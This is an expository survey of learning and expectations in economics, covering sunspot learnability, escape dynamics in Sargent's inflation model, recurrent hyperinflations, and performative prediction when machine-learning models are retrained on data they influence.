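Christiano and colleagues calculated the corresponding b, the largest real part among the eigenvalues, for standard monetary models. In a New Keynesian model with sticky prices and wages, b is 0.84, and closing two thirds of the gap takes 881 quarters (more than 200 years) by their formula and 2,343 quarters (more than 500 years) in a simulation. With flexible wages, b falls to 0.26 and the time needed falls to five or six quarters. Sticky wages matter because workers who expect inflation ask for higher wages now,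 which raises costs and prices. Raising the policy response to inflation from 1.5 to 2.5 shortens the time to between 12 and 24 quarters, while lowering it to 1.01 lengthens the time to more than a million quarters.

Such delays change a model's policy implications. When interest rates are stuck at zero, government spending is very powerful under rational expectations, because people immediately expect more inflation, which lowers the real interest rate. Under learning, expectations barely move, and Christiano and colleagues find that an extra unit of spending raises output by only about one unit.

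The delays also weaken the case against unstable equilibria. Under the fixed interest rate in the simplified economy above, b is 1.1, and by the same formula an initial error would take roughly 1,000 quarters to double. People who give more weight to recent data would approach or leave an equilibrium faster, but their expectations would never settle completely. Moll adds that learning may never converge in a complex and changing environment. He also reports that Thomas Sargent had reservations about these algorithms as accounts of real-time behaviour but liked them "as devices for selecting equilibria".

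### Reaching an equilibrium by reasoning alone

Guesnerie's eductive approach assumes common knowledge of how the economy works and of everyone's rationality. An equilibrium is eductively stable if people can deduce it from this knowledge alone, before they observe any data.

Suppose the farmers all know that nobody expects a price below 2 or above 4. If the price equals 9 minus twice the expected price, they can conclude only that it will lie between 1 and 5, which is a wider range. If it instead equals 4.5 minus half the expected price, the equilibrium is still 3, but the price must lie between 2.5 and 3.5. Everyone can work this out, so the next range is 2.75 to 3.25, and further rounds leave only 3. Each round multiplies the width of the range by the size of the slope b, so this reasoning leads to the equilibrium only if b lies between −1 and 1. The same condition applies to people who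 expect the last price to recur. In the original market, where b is −2, farmers who averaged past prices would find the price of 3, but farmers could not deduce it even with perfect knowledge of the economy and of each other's rationality.

In the bank example, depositors cannot rule out any value of p just by knowing that it lies between 0 and 1, because R maps that range onto itself. If they commonly knew that no one expected more than 40% to withdraw, they could deduce that at most 35% would, then at most 28%, and eventually that no one would. They would need no experience of earlier banks, but the 40% limit would have to be common knowledge. A private suspicion that others might expect 60% would stop the argument at its first step.

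## Whether sunspots can be learned, and what learnability can select

In the bank example, learning rules out the equilibrium at one half, but it does not rule out sunspots. Suppose depositors keep separate averages of withdrawals for rainy and dry days. If they begin by expecting 60% on rainy days and 40% on dry ones, the first average rises toward 100% and the second falls toward zero, so they learn that rain brings a run. If they begin with 42% and 40%, both averages fall toward zero, and rain stops affecting withdrawals. In this example, the weather continues to affect withdrawals only if the two starting beliefs lie on opposite sides of 50%, however close together they are.

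### From a faint belief to a strong one

In *Learning to Believe in Sunspots*, Woodford (1990) assumed that people in Azariadis's money economy learn from experience by a simple rule. They may come to rely on a sunspot even if they begin by expecting almost the same outcome in each of its states, and under certain conditions they do so with probability 1.

The curved two-state example from the discussion of resonance shows how this can happen. Today's outcome there is the expected value of −2x + x³ next period, and the signal has a 20% chance of staying where it is. Suppose people believe that x is a in one state and −a in the other. The actual outcome in the first state is then

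T(a) = 1.2a − 0.6a³.

If people believe the signal's effect is 0.01, its actual effect is 0.012. They raise their estimate, which increases the actual effect further, until the two agree at a = 0.58. If they instead start with a belief of 1, the actual effect is only 0.6, so they lower their estimate toward 0.58. Ignoring the signal is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable because even the slightest belief in the signal grows.

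Some signals fail this test. If the chance of staying is 30%, a belief of 0.01 produces only 0.008, and people learn to ignore the signal. Even with a suitable signal, the belief can grow extremely slowly. When people average all their past observations, a faint belief in the example grows roughly with the fifth root of the number of observations, so it takes 100,000 times as many observations for the belief to grow tenfold.

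### The same fluctuations under different forecasting equations

In the linear equation x(t) = b·E[x(t+1)], bounded sunspots exist only if b is above 1 or below −1. If b is above 1, people cannot learn any of them, whatever signal they watch, because they also have to learn the average level of x and their errors about it grow.

With b = −2, errors about the average shrink, so whether people can learn a sunspot depends on the rest of their forecasting equation. Suppose they use the autoregressive form, x(t) = x(t−1)/b + δ(t), where δ is the sunspot surprise. They know last period's x but not today's, and they estimate the share f of x that carries over from one period to the next. To forecast tomorrow's x they apply f twice, so the share that actually carries over is bf². The equilibrium value of f is −0.5. If people believe f is −0.6, the actual value is −0.72, and if they believe it is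 −0.4, the actual value is −0.32. Beliefs move away from −0.5 in both cases. The slope of the T-map at the equilibrium is 2 for every b, so people can never learn sunspots in this form.

Letting people see today's x before they forecast does not help them learn to use δ. Honkapohja and Mitra (2004), in *Are Non-Fundamental Equilibria Learnable in Models of Monetary Policy?*, explain that the forecast then depends only on x, with no separate response to δ. The actual outcome doesn't respond to δ either, so people learn to disregard it.

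Suppose people follow an outside index, η(t) = η(t−1)/b + δ(t), and believe that x equals k times the index. With b = −2, they expect the index to be −½η next period, so they forecast −½kη, and today's x is kη, as they believed. The resulting x series can be identical to the autoregressive one, but the coefficient −½ now describes the index, which no one's beliefs can alter. In the autoregressive form, people estimate that coefficient from outcomes that their own forecasts influence. In their 2007 paper, Evans and McGough call this a common factor sunspot because deriving it involves dividing out a factor that both sides of the equation share.

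This distinction explained why Woodford's sunspots, which follow a signal with a few states (a Markov chain), were learnable, while the autoregressive sunspots in Farmer's business-cycle models were not. Evans and Honkapohja had shown in 2003 that people can learn two-state sunspots in the linear model when b is below −1. Evans and McGough proved that learnability did not depend on the signal having only a few states. The two-state forecasting rule is a special case of the common factor form, and under that form people can learn every sunspot equilibrium of this model when b is below −1.

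Learnability is a weaker property here than in Woodford's economy, because any value of k confirms itself. People who start with k = 0 continue to ignore the index, and those who start near k = 1 end up somewhere near 1. Learning preserves an existing belief in the sunspot but does not create or strengthen one. Everyone also has to follow the same index, with exactly the right persistence.

When b is below −1, a rise in expected x lowers today's x by more than the expected rise. In overlapping-generations economies this requires an unusual response of labour supply, but Evans, Honkapohja and Marimon (2004), in *Stable Sunspot Equilibria in a Cash-in-Advance Economy*, obtained it with an ordinary one. People in their model must buy some goods with cash they already hold, and the government prints money to pay for its purchases. Learnable sunspots appear if people are sufficiently unwilling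 to shift work and consumption between periods. The relevant elasticity has to be below 1, and estimates from studies of individual workers range from 0.05 to 0.5.

Suppose people in this model value leisure as much as each kind of good and hardly discount the future. With an elasticity of 2/7, b is about −1.07 if the government buys a tenth of what people could produce by working all the time, and −0.91 if it buys almost nothing, so cutting spending that far eliminates the sunspots. With an elasticity below a quarter, they remain even when spending is close to zero. Evans and colleagues also found that raising taxes enough to balance the budget does not always eliminate them.

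### Business cycles and interest-rate rules

Sunspots are generally not learnable in the business-cycle models that made them popular. Evans and McGough had noticed that the general equations behind these models allow learnable sunspots, but they found none when they used realistic parameter values. Duffy and Xiao (2005), in *Instability of Sunspot Equilibria in Real Business Cycle Models Under Adaptive Learning*, proved why this happens in three models: Farmer and Guo's, Wen's, and one by Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe in which the government balances its budget by taxing labour.

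People can learn the sunspots only if households that expect to consume more next period consume less now, holding expected capital fixed. Households that try to keep their consumption steady would instead consume more now. In all three models, the conditions that allow sunspots also imply that households respond in this second way, so people cannot learn the sunspots.

The requirement arises because households have to learn the average level of consumption. If they already knew it, or if they used a common factor index, sunspots would be learnable only if the economy alternated between above and below normal each period. Duffy and Xiao consider such swings unrealistic. They limit their conclusion to models with one production sector and point out that sunspots can be learnable in monetary economies.

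Interest-rate rules supply examples. Suppose a central bank responds to forecasts, setting

i(t) = φπ·E[π(t+1)] + φy·E[y(t+1)].

If people expect output to be one point higher next period, households want to spend one point more today. But the bank raises the interest rate by φy, which reduces spending by σφy. With φy = 0.5 and Honkapohja and Mitra's estimate of 0.157 for 1/σ, today's output falls by about 2.2 points, much as it would in the simple equation with b = −2.2.

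Honkapohja and Mitra show that people can learn Markov sunspots if φπ is above 1 and φy is at least 2/σ, which is about 0.31 here. The central bank then satisfies the Taylor principle, and people can also learn the fundamental solution, so learnability rules out neither. If φy is below 1/σ, people cannot learn these sunspots even where they exist. Honkapohja and Mitra therefore recommend a modest response to output forecasts. In *Monetary Policy, Indeterminacy and Learning*, Evans and McGough found that some rules also allow learnable common factor sunspots when past inflation or past interest rates matter.

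The same test casts doubt on a sunspot explanation of American inflation before 1979. Honkapohja and Mitra used the rule that Clarida and colleagues had estimated for that period, which had a response to inflation of 0.83. They found that people could learn neither the fundamental solutions nor the sunspot equilibria examined in the study. They suggest that people may have been trying unsuccessfully to find an equilibrium. Records of people's forecasts could help test this idea, because forecast errors should be unsystematic in a sunspot equilibrium but persistent if learning keeps failing.

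### Sunspots in models with a unique equilibrium

All these sunspots arise in models with many rational expectations equilibria. Branch, McGough and Zhu (2022) showed in *Statistical sunspots* that irrelevant signals can still matter if people's forecasting models are slightly wrong, even when a central bank keeps b between 0 and 1, which would seem to eliminate sunspots.

Take x(t) = b·E[x(t+1)] + u(t) with b = 0.9, and let half of the shock u carry over to the next period. This model has only one non-explosive equilibrium under rational expectations. Now suppose that people cannot see u and must forecast before they know today's x. They regress x on its previous value and on an irrelevant signal, half of which also carries over each period.

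If they give the signal no weight, their best estimate is that 90% of any movement in x lasts into the next period. Only 50% of the shock itself lasts, but their forecasts prolong its effects. Now suppose they give the signal a small weight, d. Half of the signal will remain next period, so someone who understood the economy would forecast an effect of 0.5d. These people also expect 90% of the signal's effect on today's x to last, which adds 0.9d and brings their forecast to 1.4d. This forecast moves today's x by 0.9 times as much, or about 1.26d. After allowing for what the previous x already explains, the best estimate of the signal's weight is 1.09d, which is larger than the original d.

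Belief in the signal therefore grows. If its surprises are as large as those in u, people end up giving it a weight of 0.35 or −0.35, depending on whether d started positive or negative. The weight on the previous x falls to 0.81. Branch and colleagues call this a restricted perceptions equilibrium, meaning that people use the best forecasting equation of the kind they consider, but the correct equation is of a different kind. Their forecast errors are uncorrelated with the variables in their regression, so comparing the errors with those variables does not reveal the mistake.

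People could discover the rational expectations equilibrium by regressing x on an unlimited number of its past values. If they use a large but finite number, the sunspots can survive, as they did with 50 lags in one numerical example. A single person who worked out how x really behaved would forecast better than everyone else, but only slightly. In the cases that Branch and colleagues examined, a cost equal to 5% of the variance of x always outweighed the gain.

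With one lag, statistical sunspots require b above 0.8 and a hidden shock that is persistent enough. If the shock is even more persistent, the equilibria with the signal are learnable and the one without it is not. But people who never include the signal in their regressions reach the equilibrium without it.

These results show that a unique rational expectations equilibrium gives only limited protection against sunspots. In the flexible-price economy, where b is 1/φπ, satisfying the Taylor principle is not enough to exclude this kind of statistical sunspot for every hidden shock and signal. The response to inflation must be at least 1.25. The protection also depends on people using forecasting models rich enough to describe the unique equilibrium.

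The sunspots need not make the economy less stable. If the surprises in u have a variance of 1 in the example, the variance of x is 4.4 under rational expectations, 6.2 when people use the short regression without the signal, and 4.5 when they add the signal. The extra volatility therefore comes mainly from the short regression, and the signal offsets most of it. Branch and colleagues prove that the equilibria with the signal are less volatile than those without it if the hidden shock is persistent enough. In their monetary model, the best policy leads people to an equilibrium with the signal.

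### The dispute over explosive inflation

McCallum and Cochrane disagreed about whether learning can also rule out the explosive inflation paths that remain under the Taylor principle. Both accept that standard economics does not rule out these paths, so ruling them out requires a further principle.

In the flexible-price economy with the rule i(t) = 1.5π(t) + e(t), the fundamental solution is π(t) = −e(t), where e is a policy shock, half of which carries over to the next period. Another rational expectations equilibrium is π(t) = 1.5π(t−1) + 2e(t), in which inflation explodes.

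McCallum (2008), in *Inflation Determination with Taylor Rules*, starts from the premise that people have to learn from data how inflation behaves. The theory of least-squares learning makes this easy by assuming that they have ever more data on all the relevant variables, an unchanging economy, a suitable estimator and the right form of equation. McCallum argues that an equilibrium people cannot learn even under these conditions is not a plausible outcome.

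The fundamental solution passes this test. If people misjudge the effect of e on inflation, the actual effect is only a third as far from its equilibrium value as their estimate is. The explosive solution fails. Suppose people believe that inflation is 1.4 times its previous value, plus an effect of e, when the equilibrium multiple is 1.5. If they act on this belief and can see current inflation, actual inflation depends only on e. They then find no separate effect of past inflation in their data, so they lower their estimate from 1.4 and eventually reach the fundamental solution.

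In *Can Learnability Save New-Keynesian Models?*, Cochrane (2009) objected that people cannot run this regression because they do not see e. They could calculate it from inflation and the interest rate if they knew that the bank's response was 1.5. But in the fundamental solution the interest rate equals expected inflation, which is half of current inflation, so a regression of the interest rate on inflation gives 0.5. The rule i = 0.5π, which allows many equilibria, could produce the same data. On an explosive path, inflation eventually becomes much larger than the shocks, and a regression of inflation on its previous value reveals the 1.5. Cochrane concluded that the explosive equilibria are learnable and the fundamental one is not.

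"Learnable" has a different meaning in this conclusion. Cochrane asks what one person could estimate in an economy already in a given equilibrium, while McCallum asks whether the economy would reach that equilibrium while everyone is still learning. Cochrane says it is unknown whether learners would converge to an explosive equilibrium.

*Equilibrium Selection, Observability and Backward-stable Solutions* (Evans and McGough, 2018) answers McCallum's question for the case where people cannot see the shock and instead forecast inflation from its current and past values. If they expect a share f of inflation to carry over, actual inflation is −e/(1.5 − f). Inflation is therefore proportional to e whatever the value of f, and because half of e carries over, half of inflation does too. People learn that the share is one half and forecast correctly. If b is below 1, the fundamental solution remains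 learnable however many additional lags they include.

For the explosive solution, Cochrane's claim is correct in one special case. Written without the shock's level, this solution makes inflation equal to twice its last value, minus 0.75 times the value before that, plus a surprise. The solution is E-stable if people regress inflation on exactly two lags, but not if they use three or more, because some small errors in the additional coefficients then lead beliefs away from it. Evans and McGough therefore call a solution robustly learnable only if it survives any number of extra lags. The requirement is reasonable because people would not know how many lags to use, but it is an additional premise, and the result depends on it.

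Cochrane had anticipated part of this reply. People can learn that half of inflation carries over, but Cochrane calls it a "subtle trap" to conclude that they have learned the equilibrium. In the New Keynesian account, they must also know that any other level of inflation today would make inflation explode. To know that, they need to know the 1.5, which they cannot infer from data generated by the fundamental solution.

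Evans and McGough answer that people need only forecast well. The example supports them. If people expect next year's inflation to be half of today's inflation, π, the interest rate must equal 0.5π. The bank sets the rate at 1.5π + e, and the two are equal only if π = −e, so the bank's behaviour determines inflation even if nobody else knows its rule. Evans and McGough also reject Cochrane's description of the policy as a threat to move the economy to an unlearnable equilibrium, because a single path already results when people forecast, trade and revise their forecasts in turn.

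They still disagree about whether rational expectations is an assumption or an outcome of learning. If economists assume it from the start, people have to compare complete future paths, and it is fair to ask how they know what the bank would do on each. People who reach it by learning never make that comparison. Learning theory can even distinguish Cochrane's two economies. In the one with the rule i = 0.5π, b is 2, so people could not have learned the expectations that produce its data. But this will not persuade anyone who doubts that learning theory describes how people forecast.

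The case for the fundamental solution also depends on what people see and which variables they consider. Evans and McGough, like Branch and colleagues, study hidden, persistent shocks with b below 1, but Branch and colleagues find cases where people cannot learn the equilibrium without sunspots. In Evans and McGough's analysis, people know current inflation when they forecast, so a regression on one lag describes the equilibrium correctly, and the robustness test adds only further lags. In Branch and colleagues' analysis, people know only past outcomes and also consider an irrelevant signal. Branch and colleagues report that statistical sunspots exist even if people can use current outcomes, but their proof that people can learn these sunspots covers only the case where people cannot use current outcomes.

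## Escapes and recurrent regime switches when people keep learning

Most learnability results assume a gain that shrinks toward zero, which makes sense only if the economy never changes. People who suspect that it changes keep the gain constant. With a gain of 0.05, they revise their forecast by 5% of every error, and an observation loses half its influence in about 14 periods. The best gain depends on how quickly they think the economy drifts. If the quantity they forecast drifts by about 2.5 percentage points a period, and each observation contains noise of about 50 points, a gain of just under 0.05 gives the most accurate forecasts.

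The price of staying alert is that noise never averages out. Suppose the depositors in the bank example revise their forecast p̂ by

p̂(t+1) = p̂(t) + γ·[R(p̂(t)) + e(t) − p̂(t)],

where γ is the gain, R(p) = 3p² − 2p³ as before, and e is noise with variance σ². Let σ² be 0.25, a typical error of 50 points, as if people judged withdrawals from rumours. Near the good equilibrium R is almost flat, and beliefs there have a standard deviation of about √(γσ²/2). That is 8 points when γ is 0.05 and 6 points when it is 0.025. Beliefs hover around the equilibrium for as long as people keep learning.

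### How long beliefs stay in a basin

Now and then a run of shocks carries p̂ past one half, and learning then takes it on to 1. This is called an escape. Economists work out how often escapes happen with large deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies how fast the chances of rare events shrink. The theory assigns each sequence of shocks a number, which is higher the less likely the sequence is. The smallest number among the sequences that carry beliefs out of the basin determines how the average waiting time for an escape grows as the gain falls, and the sequence with that number traces the most likely escape path. *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) takes as its motto Michael Harrison's remark that an unlikely event, if it occurs, "is very likely to occur in the most likely way".

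In the bank example, learning pulls beliefs back toward zero at the rate p − R(p). The barrier that shocks have to overcome is the sum of this pull from 0 to 1/2:

∫ (p − 3p² + 2p³) dp = 1/8 − 1/8 + 1/32 = 1/32.

The cheapest shocks average twice the pull, so that beliefs climb exactly as fast as they would normally fall. Their cost is twice the barrier divided by σ², or 1/(16σ²). A smaller gain requires more shocks to line up, so the cost is divided by γ, and the expected escape time grows like

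exp(1/(16γσ²)).

With σ² = 0.25, this factor is about 150 at γ = 0.05. Halving the gain to γ = 0.025 squares the factor, to about 22,000. The factor is in units of notional time, each lasting 1/γ periods, so the two values correspond to about 3,000 and 880,000 periods. The calculation omits constant factors, so these figures are not forecasts of the waiting time.

In a typical escape, depositors see a long spell of mildly bad news, with no single remarkable shock. At γ = 0.05, the most likely path takes about 120 periods to climb from 5% to 45%, and the shocks along it average 13 points, about a quarter of the usual size of a shock.

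The formula holds in the limit of small gains. It also assumes that the noise is normally distributed with the same variance at every p, although a real share must vary less near 0 and 1. The formula for p̂ allows beliefs to fall below zero. Reflecting them at zero would change the omitted constants but not the exponent.

Because R is symmetric, leaving the panic is as hard as entering it. But suppose 5% of depositors never withdraw, so that the response is 0.95·R(p). At γ = 0.05, the factor for leaving the good equilibrium rises to about 350, while that for leaving the bad one drops to about 8. At γ = 0.025, the factors are about 125,000 and 66. As the gain shrinks, beliefs spend almost all their time near one equilibrium, here the good one. Cho and colleagues note that Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, used this property in 1993 to select equilibria in evolutionary games.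 The selection takes effect only over very long periods, and until then the equilibrium that beliefs are near depends on their history.

### A government that misreads the Phillips curve

Escapes can also happen when there is only one equilibrium. In *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999), Thomas Sargent proposed such escapes as an explanation of US disinflation, and Cho and colleagues worked out the mathematics.

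In their model, unemployment averages 5%, and only unexpected inflation lowers it (the natural-rate hypothesis). The public correctly anticipates whatever inflation the government aims for, so the best policy is to aim for zero. The government, however, doesn't know that expectations matter. It regresses unemployment on inflation and chooses the inflation rate that minimizes the sum of squared unemployment and squared inflation.

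Suppose it aims for 5% inflation every period. Inflation then varies only because of small control errors, which surprise the public, and each point of surprise lowers unemployment by one point. The regression therefore gives

unemployment = 10 − inflation.

Given this equation, 5% inflation is the best choice, so the government keeps choosing it. It believes that zero inflation would mean 10% unemployment. The true figure is 5%, but the government never discovers this because it never tries zero inflation. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium because the government's beliefs are wrong only about outcomes that never occur. It is the only such equilibrium in the model, and learning moves beliefs toward it from any starting point.

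In simulations, inflation nevertheless repeatedly drops from 5% to nearly zero, suddenly each time, and then gradually climbs back. An escape starts when, by chance, positive inflation surprises coincide with high unemployment and negative ones with low unemployment, which leads the government to estimate a weaker trade-off. If the estimated slope moves from −1 to −0.9, the government cuts its inflation target to about 4.7%. The public expects the cut, so the government sees inflation fall while unemployment stays at 5%. Since control errors are typically only 0.3 points, even this small cut strongly affects the regression. The estimated trade-off weakens again, the government makes a bigger cut, and the process stops only when inflation is near zero.

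QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, a computational lecture that reproduces the model, attributes the speed of the escape to a lag in the government's estimate of how much inflation normally varies. During the escape, that estimate still reflects the quiet period beforehand, so least squares treats the new inflation values as unusual and gives them more weight. If the estimate adjusted at once, learning would pull beliefs back toward the high-inflation equilibrium throughout the escape. The lag also explains why the escape leads to low inflation rather than higher inflation. When shocks can take only two values, the quickest route to low inflation takes 0.34 units of notional time, while the mirror-image route toward higher inflation takes 8.6.

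Low inflation does not last, because unexpected inflation does lower unemployment. The government eventually rediscovers this in its data and starts exploiting it again.

Williams (2018), in *Escape Dynamics in Learning Models*, found the same behaviour in a monopolist who estimates a demand curve without realizing that shocks to cost and demand are correlated. The firm believes customers are twice as sensitive to price as they really are, and charges about 3.3. From time to time its price jumps toward 5, the price it would choose if it knew the true demand curve, and then drifts back. When the shocks are uncorrelated, the firm's equation is correct, and Williams never saw an escape of this size in simulations of up to millions of periods. In models with a single equilibrium, large recurrent escapes generally depend on people using a wrong equation that unusual data can temporarily correct.

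### Escapes at realistic gains

Large deviations theory describes rare events, but escapes in Sargent's model are not rare at the gains economists normally use. The exponent is 5 in the bank example when γ is 0.05. In the simple version of Sargent's model, the exponent's numerator is only about 0.0005, so at a gain of 0.02 the exponent is 0.025 and the exponential factor is 1.025. QuantEcon's simulated governments first escaped after 77 periods on average at that gain, and after about 400 at a gain of 0.005. In a run of 20,000 periods with a gain of 0.02, target inflation averaged 2.5% and was above 4% only a tenth of the time, so the economy was seldom at its only equilibrium, even though that equilibrium is learnable.

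Kolyuzhnov, Bogomolova and Slobodyan (2006), in *Escape Dynamics*, made this objection in detail. In the version where the government also uses past inflation and unemployment, they found that the predicted waiting times begin to apply only at gains of about 0.00002. At that gain, if a period is a quarter of a year, the wait for the first disinflation would be 20,000 years or longer. At ordinary gains, the noise near the equilibrium is hundreds or thousands of times stronger than the pull toward it. They got better predictions by ignoring the pull and treating beliefs as a random walk. With a gain of 0.001, their formula predicts that beliefs will leave the small region around the equilibrium after about 50 periods, and in simulations they took 65.

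Williams replies that the theory predicts escapes well at plausible gains in the monopoly model and in a model of asset prices. The two findings are compatible because the theory applies only when the pull toward the equilibrium is strong enough to hold beliefs near it for a while, and in Sargent's model that pull is very weak. The objection concerns the timing of escapes more than their direction. At every gain QuantEcon reported, from 0.005 to 0.1, all the simulated governments escaped toward low inflation.

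### Did American policymakers escape?

QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* likens the simulated stabilizations to the arrival of Paul Volcker. On Sargent's account, policymakers who fitted equations to data came to believe, partly by luck, that inflation produced no lasting reduction in unemployment, and they acted on that belief.

Real policymakers probably did not learn this way. The model's government treats each new estimate as permanent, although it revises it every period, and it never experiments on purpose. It also learns only from its own regressions. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had set out the natural-rate hypothesis by 1968, so policymakers could have learned it from their argument long before 1979, without needing a chance run of data to reveal it.

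The prediction that high inflation returns also depends on the learning method. In earlier simulations by Christopher Sims and Heetaik Chung, governments learned with the Kalman filter instead of constant gain, and those that escaped high inflation then stayed near zero inflation. The decades of low inflation after the 1980s fit this version better than the constant-gain one, in which inflation soon starts to climb again.

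Ellison and Yates extended the account in *Escaping Nash and Volatile Inflation* to explain why inflation also became more stable. A government that believes in the trade-off uses inflation to offset shocks to unemployment, which makes inflation volatile, and it stops doing so when it loses that belief. In their model, escapes are more likely when there are few shocks for policy to offset. QuantEcon points out that US core inflation fell in 1980–82, when shocks were unusually large, and that most of the decline in their variance came later. This timing fits the prediction poorly if the general size of shocks is a guide to the size of those policy could offset.

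Other explanations of the fall in inflation do not involve an escape. Clarida and colleagues attribute it to a stronger policy response to inflation, while Orphanides attributes the earlier inflation to mistaken estimates of the output gap. These accounts are hard to distinguish from Sargent's using inflation data alone. Records of what policymakers believed would be more useful, because an escape requires them to have stopped believing in the trade-off between inflation and unemployment after a run of data that made it look weak.

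### Recurrent hyperinflations

Several countries had repeated bursts of very high inflation in the 1980s. *Recurrent Hyperinflations and Learning* (Marcet and Nicolini, 2003) explains them with a model in which the government prints money to cover its deficit and people learn how fast prices are rising.

A small example shows how it works. Let g be the ratio of next period's prices to this period's that people expect, and suppose they hold money worth 1 − 0.4g, since money is less attractive when prices rise quickly. If the government prints money worth 0.1 each period and expectations change slowly, the actual ratio is about

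(1 − 0.4g) / (0.9 − 0.4g).

Expected inflation of 25% is self-fulfilling, and so is 100%. If people expect 50%, prices rise by 33%, and expectations fall back toward 25%. If they expect 110%, prices rise by 167%, and expectations keep rising. The equilibrium at 100% is therefore the edge of the 25% equilibrium's basin of attraction, like p = 1/2 in the bank example.

People in Marcet and Nicolini's model choose their gain according to how accurate their forecasts have been. They average past data while their errors are small and switch to a higher, constant gain when errors become large. Evans and Honkapohja describe a resulting cycle in which inflation stays low until a run of shocks pushes expectations into the unstable region. The higher gain then makes expectations follow inflation upward until the government ends the episode by fixing the exchange rate, after which the cycle can start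 again.

Fixing the exchange rate ends a hyperinflation but does not prevent the next one, while a smaller deficit makes another hyperinflation less likely. In the example, halving the deficit to 0.05 lowers normal inflation from 25% to 10% and raises the edge of the basin from 100% to 128%. Marcet and Nicolini report that their model matches the main facts remarkably well. But deficits also changed over time and could have caused some of the episodes directly.

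### Learning that never converges

Beliefs may fail to settle even without shocks. In the crop market, where the price is 9 minus twice the expected price, learning with a constant gain γ multiplies the gap between forecast and equilibrium by 1 − 3γ each season. With a gain of 0.5, the gap halves and changes sign each season, so forecasts converge. With a gain of 0.8, the gap grows by 40% each season, so farmers who react this strongly to recent prices never learn the equilibrium that farmers with a gain of 0.5 would.

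*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (Bouchaud, 2026) reviews models in which such failures are common. One model, by Bouchaud and Doyne Farmer, resembles the bank example. The chance of an event is an S-shaped function of the average belief about it, and people discount old observations at a rate λ. Some people make mistakes or are replaced by newcomers with random beliefs, so disagreement persists forever. The average belief seems to settle but reverses suddenly at a rate of about λ·exp(−A/λ), where A is a constant. The escape calculation for the bank gives the same form, with γ in place of λ and 1/(16σ²) in place of A. Trading does not resolve the disagreement either, because prices reflect the beliefs of whoever has become rich.

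In another model, many players each choose between two actions, and their rewards depend on a random but fixed network of influences among them. Although nothing in the environment changes, the players either get stuck in a poor outcome or never stop revising their choices. When their interests are aligned, the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of players, and tiny details determine which one they reach. As their interests come into conflict, play shifts from stable outcomes to chaos and then to nearly regular cycles. Like the farmers, the players do better when they remember rewards for longer. A little randomness in their choices also helps.

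In a third model, firms adjust prices and output in response to shortages and surpluses. If they react too strongly, the economy fluctuates forever without reaching the usual competitive equilibrium, even though that equilibrium still exists. When the economy does converge, convergence can become extremely slow as the economy approaches the point where no equilibrium is feasible.

Bouchaud argues that the burden of proof should fall on economists who assume that a large economy quickly reaches a stable equilibrium. The models show that the existence of an equilibrium is a poor reason to expect an economy to reach it, but not that actual economies have the strong reactions or tangled influences that prevent convergence. Bouchaud acknowledges that the data have not clearly confirmed any precise prediction from these models.

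## Machine-learning models retrained on the data they influence

Economists have to guess how people learn, but a company that uses a predictive model chooses the learning rule itself. It trains the model on past data, deploys it, collects new data and trains it again. If people react to the predictions, the new data partly reflect the old model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that charges customers more interest if it predicts they will default, which makes default more likely. A school that predicts a student will drop out may offer extra help, which makes dropping out less likely. Researchers call such predictions performative, after the philosophers' term for utterances, such as promises, that perform an act.

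*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this feedback with a distribution map. For each model θ, the map gives the distribution of data, D(θ), that appears once the model is in use. It extends the response function R, which gives one outcome for one public forecast, to models that make a different prediction for each person and may change people's characteristics as well as their outcomes. The basic version has no memory, so using the same model twice produces the same distribution both times.

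### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if it fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if its error on the data it produces is no larger than any other model's error would be on the data that model would produce.

Suppose a bank's model forecasts the same probability of withdrawal, p, for every depositor, and a share R(p) = 3p² − 2p³ of them then withdraw. R(p) is the forecast with the smallest squared error on the resulting data, so retraining replaces p with R(p). The stable forecasts, which retraining leaves unchanged, are 0, 1/2 and 1. The forecasts 0 and 1 are also optimal, because they predict every depositor's behaviour correctly. A forecast of 1/2 matches the share who withdraw but doesn't distinguish them from those who stay. Its average squared error is 1/4, the highest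 of any forecast.

An optimal model need not be stable. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same can happen with videos. Suppose visitors to a website would finish 70% of videos of one kind and 30% of another, equally common kind. The site promotes videos with high predictions, which raises or lowers the actual share by a fifth of the prediction's distance above or below 50%. Predictions of 75% and 25% match the resulting shares, so they are stable: retraining would not change them. Predictions of 83% and 17% lead to actual shares of 77% and 23%, so retraining would change them. But these predictions are optimal because they make visitors more predictable, which reduces the average squared error to 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable predictions.

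Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits a model to current data, from steering, which changes the data to make prediction easier. On the data from the stable model, the exaggerated predictions would have an error of 0.194, which is higher than the stable model's, but steering reduces their error by more than this difference.

A company can check whether its model is stable by retraining it on the data the model produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to check whether the model is optimal, the company would have to know what data every other model would produce.

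### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if

εL/m < 1.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd, measured by how far the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. L is the smoothness of the loss (the measure of error), which limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. The loss's strong convexity, m, is the least amount by which it curves upward.

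The proof compares two models that differ by d. They produce data that differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the expected loss by at most εLd. The loss's curvature then limits the shift in its minimum to at most εLd/m. Each round of retraining therefore shrinks the distance between any two models to at most εL/m times what it was, so there can be only one stable model.

With a single forecast and a loss of half the squared error, L and m are both 1, and ε is the largest absolute slope of R. In the bank example ε is 1.5, so the condition fails, as it must when there are three stable forecasts.

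The retraining condition matches the one for crop-market farmers who expect the last price to recur (b between −1 and 1). The condition for farmers who average past prices is weaker (b < 1). *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) derives both conditions for machine-learning models with a linear response. Full retraining in each round converges only if b is between −1 and 1. If the company instead makes a small correction after each observation, and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate, the model converges whenever b is below 1, however negative it is. The condition therefore depends on how strongly the learning rule reacts to the latest data.

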